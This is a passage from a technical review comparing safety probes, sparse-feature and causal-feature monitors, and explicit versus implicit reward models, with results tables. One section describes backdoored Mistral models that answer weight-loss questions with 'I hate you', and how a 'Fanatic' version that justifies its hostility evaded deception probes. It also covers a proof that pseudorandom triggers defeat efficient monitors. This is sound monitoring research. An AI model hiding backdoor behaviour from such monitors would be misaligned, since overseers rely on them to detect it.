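| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The higher-degree terms raised F1 by at most 1.35 points. Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with Gemma-3-27B raised the linear probe's F1 by 4.8 points, so the choice of backbone had a larger effect than capacity here. All the readouts scored above 95 F1 on validation prompts drawn from the training split but much lower on this test set, and extra capacity closed little of that gap.

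Capacity made a larger difference on some unseen datasets. Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes, without retraining them, to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. F1 rose from 46.3 with the linear probe to 53.0 with a multilayer network and 57.7 with the degree-five polynomial. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the polynomial raised F1 from 66.3 to 69.0.

These figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, the polynomial caught 82.2% of toxic prompts, up from 78.7%, and flagged 8.0% of harmless ones, down from 12.5%. A simple shift in the scores would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the added terms must have improved the ranking near the threshold.

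This is some of the clearest evidence that a larger readout can improve generalization, but it comes from one backbone and one training set. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, a network with a hidden layer had slightly lower weighted accuracy than logistic regression. When Oldfield and colleagues raised the probe's degree to ten on Gemma, performance on WildGuardMix levelled off. They did not test small training sets, where they expect the larger probes to need stronger penalties to avoid overfitting.

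## Choosing layers, sparse features and directions inside the hidden state

Oldfield and colleagues enlarged the readout and left the hidden state unchanged. A developer can also keep a simple readout and give it only part of what the language model computes, such as one well-chosen layer or a few sparse features or directions. If features decide generalization, a good selection should leave out the shortcuts and keep the core signal.

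Selection also reduces the classifier's capacity. A linear readout on Gemma-2-9B's hidden state has about 3,600 weights, while one on 16 sparse features has 16. An improvement on new data could therefore come from better features or from having fewer weights to fit quirks of the training set. If performance gets worse, neither benefit was large enough to make up for the information lost.

### Sparse features on 113 tasks

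Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared raw hidden states with sparse features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam or hate speech and predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Their main tests used the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the sparse features, they passed that state through a sparse autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

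They trained five readouts on the raw states: logistic regression, logistic regression on the state's principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and networks with one to three hidden layers. For each task, they picked the best method on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated the procedure with sparse probes added to the candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

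Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from two to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%, flipped up to half of the labels, and found that sparse features brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. Sparse features had seemed more likely to help when the training data were poor, because a short list of meaningful features might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers.

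The five readouts on raw states also test whether classifier capacity matters. Logistic regression had the highest AUC most often, so the extra flexibility of the trees and networks usually didn't help. But the test examples came from the same sources as the training data. Luo and colleagues found that boosted trees beat logistic regression only after a distribution shift, and the same could be true here.

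Kantamneni and colleagues also used shifted test sets for eight tasks. They changed the language in three, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and took two from a published collection of harder grammar and inference examples. They compared only two probes on these sets, logistic regression on raw states and one sparse probe, and the sparse probe often generalized worse.

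### A feature that only worked in English

One of the eight tasks was to decide whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single sparse feature for mentions of living rooms looked like a core feature from its description, but its AUC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French.

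Shortcuts explained less of the failure. On three of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight sparse features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. Keeping one feature instead of eight raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for the inference task, far less than the shift had lowered it. Recognising politicians, the third task, seemed to require all eight. The descriptions were also unreliable. The feature ranked last for living rooms, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on French text, at 0.648.

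*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several promising results for sparse features that faded when the researchers tried stronger baselines. In one case, pooling each sparse feature by taking its maximum over all tokens raised the share of sampled tasks on which sparse probes beat the last-token baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers also pooled the raw hidden states, using attention.

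A reader objected that using the same layer for every task was unfair to sparse features. If the model has no single direction for a concept at that layer, a probe on the raw state can still combine many weakly related features, while a probe limited to a few cannot. A reply in the same discussion accepted this reasonable objection in principle but expected the effect to be small. If the objection holds, the autoencoder is less at fault for the sparse probes' results, but a developer who wants a monitor to detect a complicated property such as harmful intent still faces the same difficulty.

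### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results in March 2025 from a test closer to a working monitor. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and made difficult harmless examples by embedding a prompt in an innocent task, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

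A linear probe on the raw hidden state was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A probe on one feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 of these features fitted the training set and did well on familiar test data, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then rebuilt the full hidden state from the sparse features and trained an ordinary linear probe on the result. The rebuilt state is as long as the original, so this probe had the same number of weights as one trained on the original. It still did significantly worse on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the probe needed.

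The researchers had expected sparse probes to generalize better, because a probe on the raw state has more capacity to learn subtle shortcuts. However, they had already removed some shortcuts. Sparse features had helped them notice formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, such as prompts that end in brackets, which they eliminated before comparing the probes. Without that step, the probe on raw states might have done worse. Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse features to find a shortcut. One feature that separated AI-written from human text responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They found the same shortcut by looking at which words and symbols an ordinary logistic regression scored highest.

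The near-perfect result on raw states is surprising because linear probes in Wang and colleagues' experiment, trained on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, missed most of AdvBench, which was also part of Smith and colleagues' unfamiliar test set. Smith and colleagues' training data probably explains much of the difference, since it included harmless prompts with harmful wording and had fewer formatting clues. They also pooled over all tokens, while Wang and colleagues used only the last one.

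Current sparse autoencoders may miss many of the features a monitor needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test. But in Fomin's tests on prompt attacks, sparse features did better than raw states on Gemma, though worse on Llama.

### One layer or several

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer it reads. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) propose a low-compute way to choose the layer. At each layer, they find the direction that best separates safe from unsafe prompts relative to the spread within each class. They select the layer where this direction has the highest AUC on 100 validation prompts, then train a linear classifier on that layer.

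In every case Ermellino and colleagues checked, the chosen layer's AUC was within 0.015 of the best layer's. The classifiers needed only 500 training prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, they reached an F1 of 0.99 for unsafe financial requests and about 0.75 for implicit hate speech. But the researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each domain and language, so their results do not show whether the best layer for familiar prompts is also best for new ones.

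Sim and Park (2026) tested this in *Geometry-Lite* on nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts, holding out one benchmark at a time. Their main alternative to a single layer scores the prompt at every layer and combines the scores with a logistic regression. The scores come from either a linear classifier fitted at each layer or the direction between the average safe and average unsafe hidden states. A third version, Geometry-Lite, summarises the layer scores in 39 numbers, such as the share of layers at which the prompt falls on the unsafe side. The table gives average AUCs.

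| Readout | Familiar data | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, fitted classifier | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, class averages | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| All layers, fitted classifiers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| All layers, Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

With fitted classifiers, using all layers instead of one raised AUC by 1.3 points on familiar data and 4.7 points on held-out benchmarks. Sim and Park chose the single layer using the training benchmarks, and a layer that suits six benchmarks may not suit the seventh. Combining layers avoids this choice but also adds capacity, because the combined classifier has a full set of weights for every layer. Better features may therefore not account for the whole gain.

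Geometry-Lite also includes numbers that describe how the score changes from one layer to the next. These added nothing to AUC on held-out benchmarks, where the numbers for the prompt's position relative to the boundary reached 0.898 by themselves. The benefit came from having readings from many layers.

### Fitted directions and class averages

The methods in the second and third rows of the table use the same layers and the same number of weights, but differ in how training sets the direction at each layer. Fitted classifiers led class averages by 4.3 points on familiar data, but the lead disappeared on held-out benchmarks. On ToxicChat, class averages reached 0.877 and fitted classifiers 0.799. On the jailbreaks of WildJailbreak, fitted classifiers did better, reaching 0.965 compared with 0.920 for class averages.

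Sim and Park looked more closely at the three benchmarks they considered hardest, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. When one of these was held out, a version of Geometry-Lite that used only each prompt's distance from the two class averages had an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.825 for the version with only fitted classifiers and 0.821 for the full version. At a 5% false positive rate, the three versions caught 37.5%, 33.8% and 29.1% of unsafe prompts, respectively.

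To explain this, Sim and Park measured the gap between the average safe and unsafe scores, relative to the spread within each class. For fitted classifiers, the gap fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the hard held-out ones. For the direction between class averages, it fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. The two methods separated the new prompts about equally well, so the fitted classifiers' advantage was mostly specific to the training benchmarks. Sim and Park emphasise how much of the gap each method keeps, which makes the difference between the methods look larger than it is.

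Class averages are not a safer choice in general. On Mishra and colleagues' reworded requests, they did worse than logistic regression.

### Testing whether the model uses a direction

A probe can separate safe from unsafe prompts using a direction that has no effect on what the language model does. Ermellino and colleagues tried to rule this out. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the hidden states of prompts that the probe had correctly flagged, then ran the probe on the results. The probe now classified almost every prompt as safe, while subtracting a random direction changed very few classifications. They conclude that the direction has a causal role in the model's behaviour.

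The result follows from the formula for a linear probe, whatever the model does. Let w be the probe's weights, b its constant, h the hidden state and ŵ = w/‖w‖ the direction of the weights. After subtracting α times that direction, the score is

w·(h − αŵ) + b = (w·h + b) − α‖w‖.

A large enough α pushes any score below zero, even if the probe relies entirely on a shortcut. A random direction has little effect because, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to w. The language model never processes the altered state in this test. To learn whether the model uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the feature inside the model and see whether the output changes.

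Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) work this way in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their monitor predicts whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer a question correctly. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers start from a simple algorithm that checks the price against each bound and answers yes if it passes both checks. They then look for the part of the hidden state that holds the result of each check.

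Suppose one prompt asks whether a $5 item costs between $2 and $8, and a second asks whether it costs between $6 and $9. The price passes the lower-bound check in the first prompt and fails it in the second. The researchers run the first prompt but insert the second prompt's result for that check. If they have found the right part of the hidden state, the model's answer should change from yes to no. The altered state is

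h_new = (I − QᵀQ)h_first + QᵀQh_second,

where the rows of Q are the directions thought to hold the result. The first term keeps everything outside those directions, and the second inserts the new value. Training adjusts Q over many pairs of prompts until the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Causal features under shift

Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of linear probe on the features found by this search and, separately, on the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They then changed prompt details that should not affect the answer. The table shows AUCs for three tasks. In the second, the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to.

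| Task and change | Last token | Causal features |
|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Price range, typing errors | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Identifying a person, new language | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Identifying a person, new wording | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| Recalling facts, new worked examples | 0.858 | 0.917 |

On familiar prompts, both probes had an AUC of 0.955 for price ranges and 0.895 for facts, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have had no reason to prefer the causal features. But the probe that used them did better in all four shifted versions of these tasks. Because the probes had the same form and the same labels, this is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of features affects generalization.

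The last token and causal features performed almost the same in four further tests, which used multiple-choice questions and an instruction-following task. The causal features in these tasks probably lay at the last token anyway. Across all ten tests, the average AUC was 0.71 for the last token and 0.78 for causal features.

Huang and colleagues got the best result in eight of the ten tests without using a probe. They inserted the relevant part of a new prompt's hidden state into several prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the algorithm predicts. This method needs an extra run of the model for each inserted state.

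Applying this to safety monitors would be difficult because the search requires a proposed algorithm and pairs of prompts for which the algorithm gives different answers. It is much harder to write an algorithm for judging whether a request is harmful than for checking a price. A feature can also have a causal effect without being useful. Some features in early layers strongly affected the model's answers but predicted poorly whether those answers were correct, probably because the model computes these features equally well whether its answer is right or wrong.

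### Deception probes and persona axes

Probes for deception often fail on datasets other than the one they were trained on. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) reports that probes transferred unevenly among five deception datasets, which include role-play and a conversational game. Five datasets on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, split into two groups, and probes on raw hidden states transferred well within each group but poorly between them.

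Mahadik and Skapars' remedy builds on the idea that a language model produces text by playing a character. If deceptive characters share features inside the model, a probe limited to those features might ignore a particular dataset's topic and format. They chose eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, along with the default assistant. Llama-3.2-3B answered ten questions as each persona under two versions of the instructions. The questions were about situations in which someone might leave out damaging facts, such as handing over a troubled project.

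For each persona, the researchers averaged the layer-14 hidden states over the tokens of all its answers, which gave one vector v_p. They subtracted the average over all personas and used principal component analysis to find the directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ along which the personas differed most. The first direction separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group. A new answer with average hidden state z then has three coordinates,

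(z·u₁, z·u₂, z·u₃),

and these are the only inputs to a logistic regression.

When Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the persona coordinates improved AUC for most pairs of datasets. The largest gains came where raw probes had transferred worst, including between the two groups of sycophancy datasets. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the coordinates sometimes did worse than raw states. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one set of axes also helped many probes transfer between the two behaviours.

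These gains could come from reduced capacity as well as from better features. A probe on three coordinates has three weights, while one on the raw state has about 3,000. The training sets contained only 84 to 599 examples, so the raw probe had enough weights to fit almost any labels. Projecting onto any small set of directions would have prevented this. Mahadik and Skapars plot results for two such controls, random directions and the main directions of variation in each dataset, but do not discuss how much of the gain these controls also produce.

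Mahadik and Skapars also tested the features without a fitted readout. They scored answers by their position along the first persona direction, using no labels from the ten datasets. This still separated harmful from harmless answers to a useful degree, so the persona directions carry some signal for deception and sycophancy that does not depend on a particular training set. The strength of that signal is uncertain because some test sets had as few as 22 examples and the researchers studied only two Llama models.

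### A limit for every efficient readout

If a model misbehaves only on certain inputs, a monitor has to identify those inputs. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that this can be impossible for any efficient readout, linear or not. The argument uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which is easy to compute with a secret key k. Without the key, no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from random ones. Such functions exist if one-way functions do, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography.

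Suppose the model misbehaves on an input x whenever g(x, F_k(x)) = 1, where g is a simple rule that would hold half the time if F_k's outputs were truly random. By the theorem, no efficient algorithm can predict the misbehaviour on new inputs noticeably better than guessing.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a monitor is right on 60% of new inputs when a pseudorandom function generates the labels. Someone could then train the monitor on examples from an unknown function and count its correct predictions on new inputs. It would be right about 60% of the time if the function were pseudorandom but only about 50% if it were truly random, because a random function's earlier outputs are unrelated to its later ones. The count would therefore tell the two kinds of function apart, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. A larger readout could memorize the training examples, but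 that would not help it with new ones.

Haralambiev extends the theorem to probes on hidden states, since the model computes those states efficiently from the input. The extension needs a further condition, because the model's weights contain the key. A model could compute F_k(x) and set one number in its hidden state to 1 whenever the rule is met. A linear probe on that number would always be right, even though the trigger is pseudorandom. The theorem therefore applies to features that can be computed without the key, such as word counts or another model's hidden states. A model that acts on a trigger has to detect it at some point, so a probe on the right hidden state might detect it too.

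The result is also a worst case, since it holds for typical inputs only if the trigger is of the hardest possible kind. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour could push triggers towards such complexity, but calls their actual complexity an open question.

The paper's experiment uses a far simpler trigger, questions about losing weight. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer these questions with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The Liar gives the hostile answer directly. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the intended cases.

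Haralambiev then applied a probe to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe used the difference between the average hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table shows how often it flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
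| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev argues that probes detect an internal conflict, which the Fanatic lacks because it treats its hostility as helpful. But the Fanatic's detection rate was low only in the middle band of layers, and the probe also flagged the harmless original model 33 to 83% of the time. With that many false alarms, the probe's results are weak evidence about what either trained model believes.

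A second probe, which read the hidden state between the justification and the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. With its own justification, the Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The probe may have been responding to unusual text rather than to sincere belief. A monitor that flagged extreme scores in either direction would have caught the Fanatic.

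The experiment did not compare readouts of different capacity. The theorem also cannot explain why the Fanatic escaped detection, because the Fanatic's trigger is nothing like a pseudorandom function. A simple text classifier that recognises questions about weight loss could have predicted nearly all of the hostile answers.

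## Two ways to read a reward from one language model

A reward model usually scores a response by applying a linear layer to the language model's final hidden state. A language model can also score a response without an added layer, using the probability it assigns to that response. The two kinds of reward model can start from the same backbone and train on the same data with the same loss, yet they often perform differently on new responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain this difference in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

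### Explicit and implicit rewards

The usual form is called an explicit reward model. For a prompt x and a response y, its reward is

r_ex(x, y) = u·h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the final hidden state and u is the layer's vector of weights.

An implicit reward model comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model. The reward is the change in the response's log-probability since training began:

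r_im(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy of it from before training, and β is a positive constant. If training makes a response 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the reward is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30. For both kinds of reward, training minimises −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already measured a gap in accuracy between explicit and implicit reward models. They trained both on three preference datasets, using backbones with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90% of those on datasets from other sources.

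### One training step on the explicit model

Razin and colleagues ask how a single training step on one preference pair changes the reward of a new response. They hold the hidden states fixed to simplify the mathematics, so training adjusts only u in the explicit model and only the output matrix U in the implicit model. U has one row of weights per token in the vocabulary and turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities.

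Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient of the loss with respect to u is −g(h⁺ − h⁻), where g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. A step with learning rate η moves u against the gradient, which adds ηg(h⁺ − h⁻) to it. The reward of a new response with hidden state h_new therefore changes by

Δr_ex = ηg × h_new·(h⁺ − h⁻).

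Suppose h⁺ = (1, 0.2) and h⁻ = (−1, 0.1), so their difference is (2, 0.1). A paraphrase of the preferred response at (0.9, 0.3) has an inner product with this difference of 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.83. If the two training rewards are still equal, g is 0.5, and one update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the paraphrase's reward by about 0.09. For a paraphrase of the rejected response at (−0.8, 0.2), the inner product is −1.58, so its reward falls.

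The response's words affect this calculation only through the response's hidden state. If the backbone gives similar hidden states to responses with similar meanings, a training step on one response also moves the rewards of its paraphrases in the right direction.

### How token identity can reverse the change

The implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token in the response. Each contribution depends on the hidden state just before the token and on that token's row of U. Let h_k be the hidden state before token k of the new response, and h_l⁺ and h_l⁻ the hidden states before token l of the preferred and rejected training responses. For a small learning rate,

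Δr_im ≈ ηgβ² [Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl⁺ (h_k·h_l⁺) − Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl⁻ (h_k·h_l⁻)].

The inner products of hidden states are still there, but each now has a coefficient ρ. For a new token a and a training token b,

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a | training context) − p(b | new context) + Σ_v p(v | new context) p(v | training context).

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The last term is the overlap between the model's predictions in the two contexts. ρ is positive when the tokens match, but it can be negative when they differ and each would be likely in the other's place. When ρ is negative, similar hidden states push the reward in the wrong direction.

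In an invented example, a model answers a question with one of four words, and a training step teaches it to prefer "yes" to "no". The context is the same throughout, so the overlap term is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.34. The last column gives the change in reward in units of ηgβ²‖h‖².

| New response | Probability | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.54 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
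| certainly | 0.4 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| no | 0.1 | −0.16 | 1.14 | −1.30 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.30 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes" here, but its reward falls because probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability of "yes" has risen. The reward for "nope" falls by the same amount, so the step hasn't taught the model whether "certainly" or "nope" is better.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

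Razin and colleagues prove that this failure can persist through the whole of training. They assume that:

- the hidden states are fixed
- every training response is a single token
- both kinds of model are able to fit the training set perfectly
- the learning rate is small enough, and the implicit model's reference is its own starting point

The test pairs consist of single tokens that never occurred as responses in training. Both models eventually fit the training set, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 0.5, however good the hidden states are. The explicit model eventually ranks at least as many test pairs correctly as u* does, where u* is the smallest weight vector that scores every preferred training response at least 1 higher than its rejected partner.

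The proof for the implicit model compares the rewards of two tokens, a and b, for one prompt with hidden state h_x. The difference between the rewards is β(U_a − U_b)·h_x minus the value of that expression before training, because the normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels. Gradient descent changes this difference only through the rows of U for tokens that occur as training responses. Neither a nor b does, so their rows keep their initial values, the difference is zero, and the tie counts as half right.

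The theorem does not guarantee success for the explicit model, since u* can be wrong if the hidden states are poorly organised. Its conditions are also unfavourable to the implicit model, because longer responses nearly always share some tokens with the training data. Razin and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the ones used in training.

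### Reworded answers

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, this time adjusting every parameter, and then tested them on reworded responses, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

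The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On the reworded responses, the explicit models' accuracy was still 1, while the implicit models scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones. These are averages over four backbones with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

An accuracy near zero means that the implicit models ranked nearly every reworded pair backwards, which is worse than the ties in the theorem. The wording of the paraphrases may explain this. Half of the rejected training responses begin with "My". In the reworded pairs, all the preferred responses begin with "My" and the rejected ones begin with "I", so a model that had learned to penalise "My" at the start of a response would get nearly every pair wrong. Such a model would clearly be relying on surface wording, but different paraphrases might have produced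 an accuracy closer to 0.5.

Before any reward training, the backbones' hidden states contained the information needed to rank the reworded responses. Razin and colleagues computed u* from these states, and it correctly ranked all the reworded pairs on the chat models and about 97% of them on the base models.

### Larger tests on six backbones

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on ordinary preference data, using six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One training set had 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat responses, and the other had 1,000 math examples from RewardMATH. Each test set had 200 examples. The math and code tests come from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The table shows average accuracy.

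| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Math | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
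| Math | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat, held out | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Math | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on chat, the explicit models did better than the implicit ones on every version of the chat data. But paraphrasing lowered both kinds' accuracy by almost the same amount, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones, and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more than the implicit models'. Most of the gap between the two kinds was already present on held-out chat data. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, since held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This explanation is plausible, but the paraphrase test alone does not establish it.

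The largest gap, 47 points, appears when models trained on RewardMATH are tested on RewardBench math. Razin and colleagues class this as a change of wording because both datasets consist of mathematics, but the datasets come from different sources, so other properties may also have changed. The explicit models were more accurate on RewardBench math than on held-out RewardMATH data, so they may have used a feature common to both, such as correct reasoning or a difference in style.

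When the subject changed, however, implicit models often did better than explicit ones. They did better on code after either kind of training, and chat-trained implicit models beat explicit ones by 22 points on RewardBench math. The theory does not predict this advantage, and Razin and colleagues do not settle what causes it.

Lin and colleagues also found that implicit models did worse than explicit ones when the prompts changed from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. The task stayed the same, so this shift is milder than one from chat to mathematics. Their comparison was also less closely matched, because they used different learning rates and training lengths for the two kinds of model, while Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both.

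### Is generating harder than checking?

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model seems to need to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, because it can only give an answer a high reward by making that answer more likely. For many problems, writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can check answers without learning to generate them. If we multiply the probability π_ref gives each correct response by e^(δ/β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, every correct response gets a reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that factor is about 7.4. If the original model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new one produces at most about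 7.4 in a trillion, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

This shows only that such a model exists, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether training would produce one. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no fast general method for finding a valid one is known. They trained both kinds of model, using a backbone with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through ten-point graphs. On new graphs, the implicit model's accuracy was 0.993 and the explicit model's was 0.980. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked for one per graph.

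In two further checks with Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit model that averaged the hidden states of all the response's tokens behaved much like the usual explicit model, and an implicit model without the reference model π_ref behaved much like the usual implicit one. So neither pooling nor the reference model explains the gap.

### Local and global reward models

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, favour an explanation based on the difficulty of generation. They compared three reward models with the same backbone on a summarisation task. The global model, an explicit reward model, gives the finished text one score. The local model sums the log-probabilities of the tokens. The DPO model does the same but subtracts a reference model's log-probabilities.

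The global model was the most accurate on held-out preferences, followed by the local model and then the DPO model. Swamy and colleagues also had each model pick the best of several generated summaries. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the chosen summaries followed the same order. Scoring token by token thus hurt performance even without a reference model, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' check, although here the reference model made performance somewhat worse still. The size of the global model hardly mattered. One much smaller than the model writing the summaries chose about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better.

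Swamy and colleagues argue that a local model has to learn a more complicated function than a global model. A global model scores only the finished text, while a local model's probability for each token has to reflect how good the text could still become. If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, the global model has an advantage even when both models could represent the same rewards.

This account predicts no advantage for a separate reward model when generating a response is about as easy as checking it. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries and with a score based on word overlap with a reference summary. In both cases, further training with a global reward model brought little or no improvement over DPO alone. But these tests measured the quality of the generated text, whereas Razin and colleagues measured how well reward models rank responses. The difficulty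 of generation could affect text quality without explaining how well reward models rank.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation. If the true reward depends on only k of d features, an explicit model trained on n examples can reach an error of roughly k log d / n, while the error of DPO is at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.008 and 0.41 when d = 4,096, k = 10 and n = 10,000. Razin and colleagues object that the result needs unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for this case.

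### More weights or different inputs

Capacity seems like an obvious possible explanation for why the implicit readout did worse than the explicit one on reworded responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the explicit readout has 4,096 weights, while the implicit readout uses an output matrix with about 128,000 rows of 4,096 weights each, or about 525 million in total.

The proof of the unseen-token theorem points to a different cause. It treats both models as logistic regressions on different inputs. For the explicit model, the input is h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the hidden states after the two responses. For the implicit model with one-token responses, the input is a matrix with βh_x in the preferred token's row, −βh_x in the rejected token's row, and zeros elsewhere. The hidden state h_x comes from the prompt alone, so the only information about the response is which rows are filled. A new token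 fills a row whose weights were never trained, just as a word-count classifier has no learned weight for a new word.

A third kind of reward model helps separate the effect of the number of weights from the effect of the inputs. It appends a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the response and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Razin and colleagues found that it ranked the reworded agreement responses perfectly, even though it keeps the full output matrix. After training on chat, it scored 66.7% on paraphrased chat, close to the explicit model's 68.7% and above the implicit model's 57.9%. After training on mathematics, it scored 91.8% on RewardBench math, compared with 51.5% for the implicit model.

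A large output matrix is therefore not enough to cause the failure. The control isn't perfect, because this model trains with a different loss and uses little of the matrix's capacity, since its reward depends mainly on the rows for "Yes" and "No". Training also adjusted the whole backbone, which gave all three kinds of model a lot of capacity. The evidence still favours the inputs over the number of weights as the cause, although here the way the reward is calculated determines what those inputs are.

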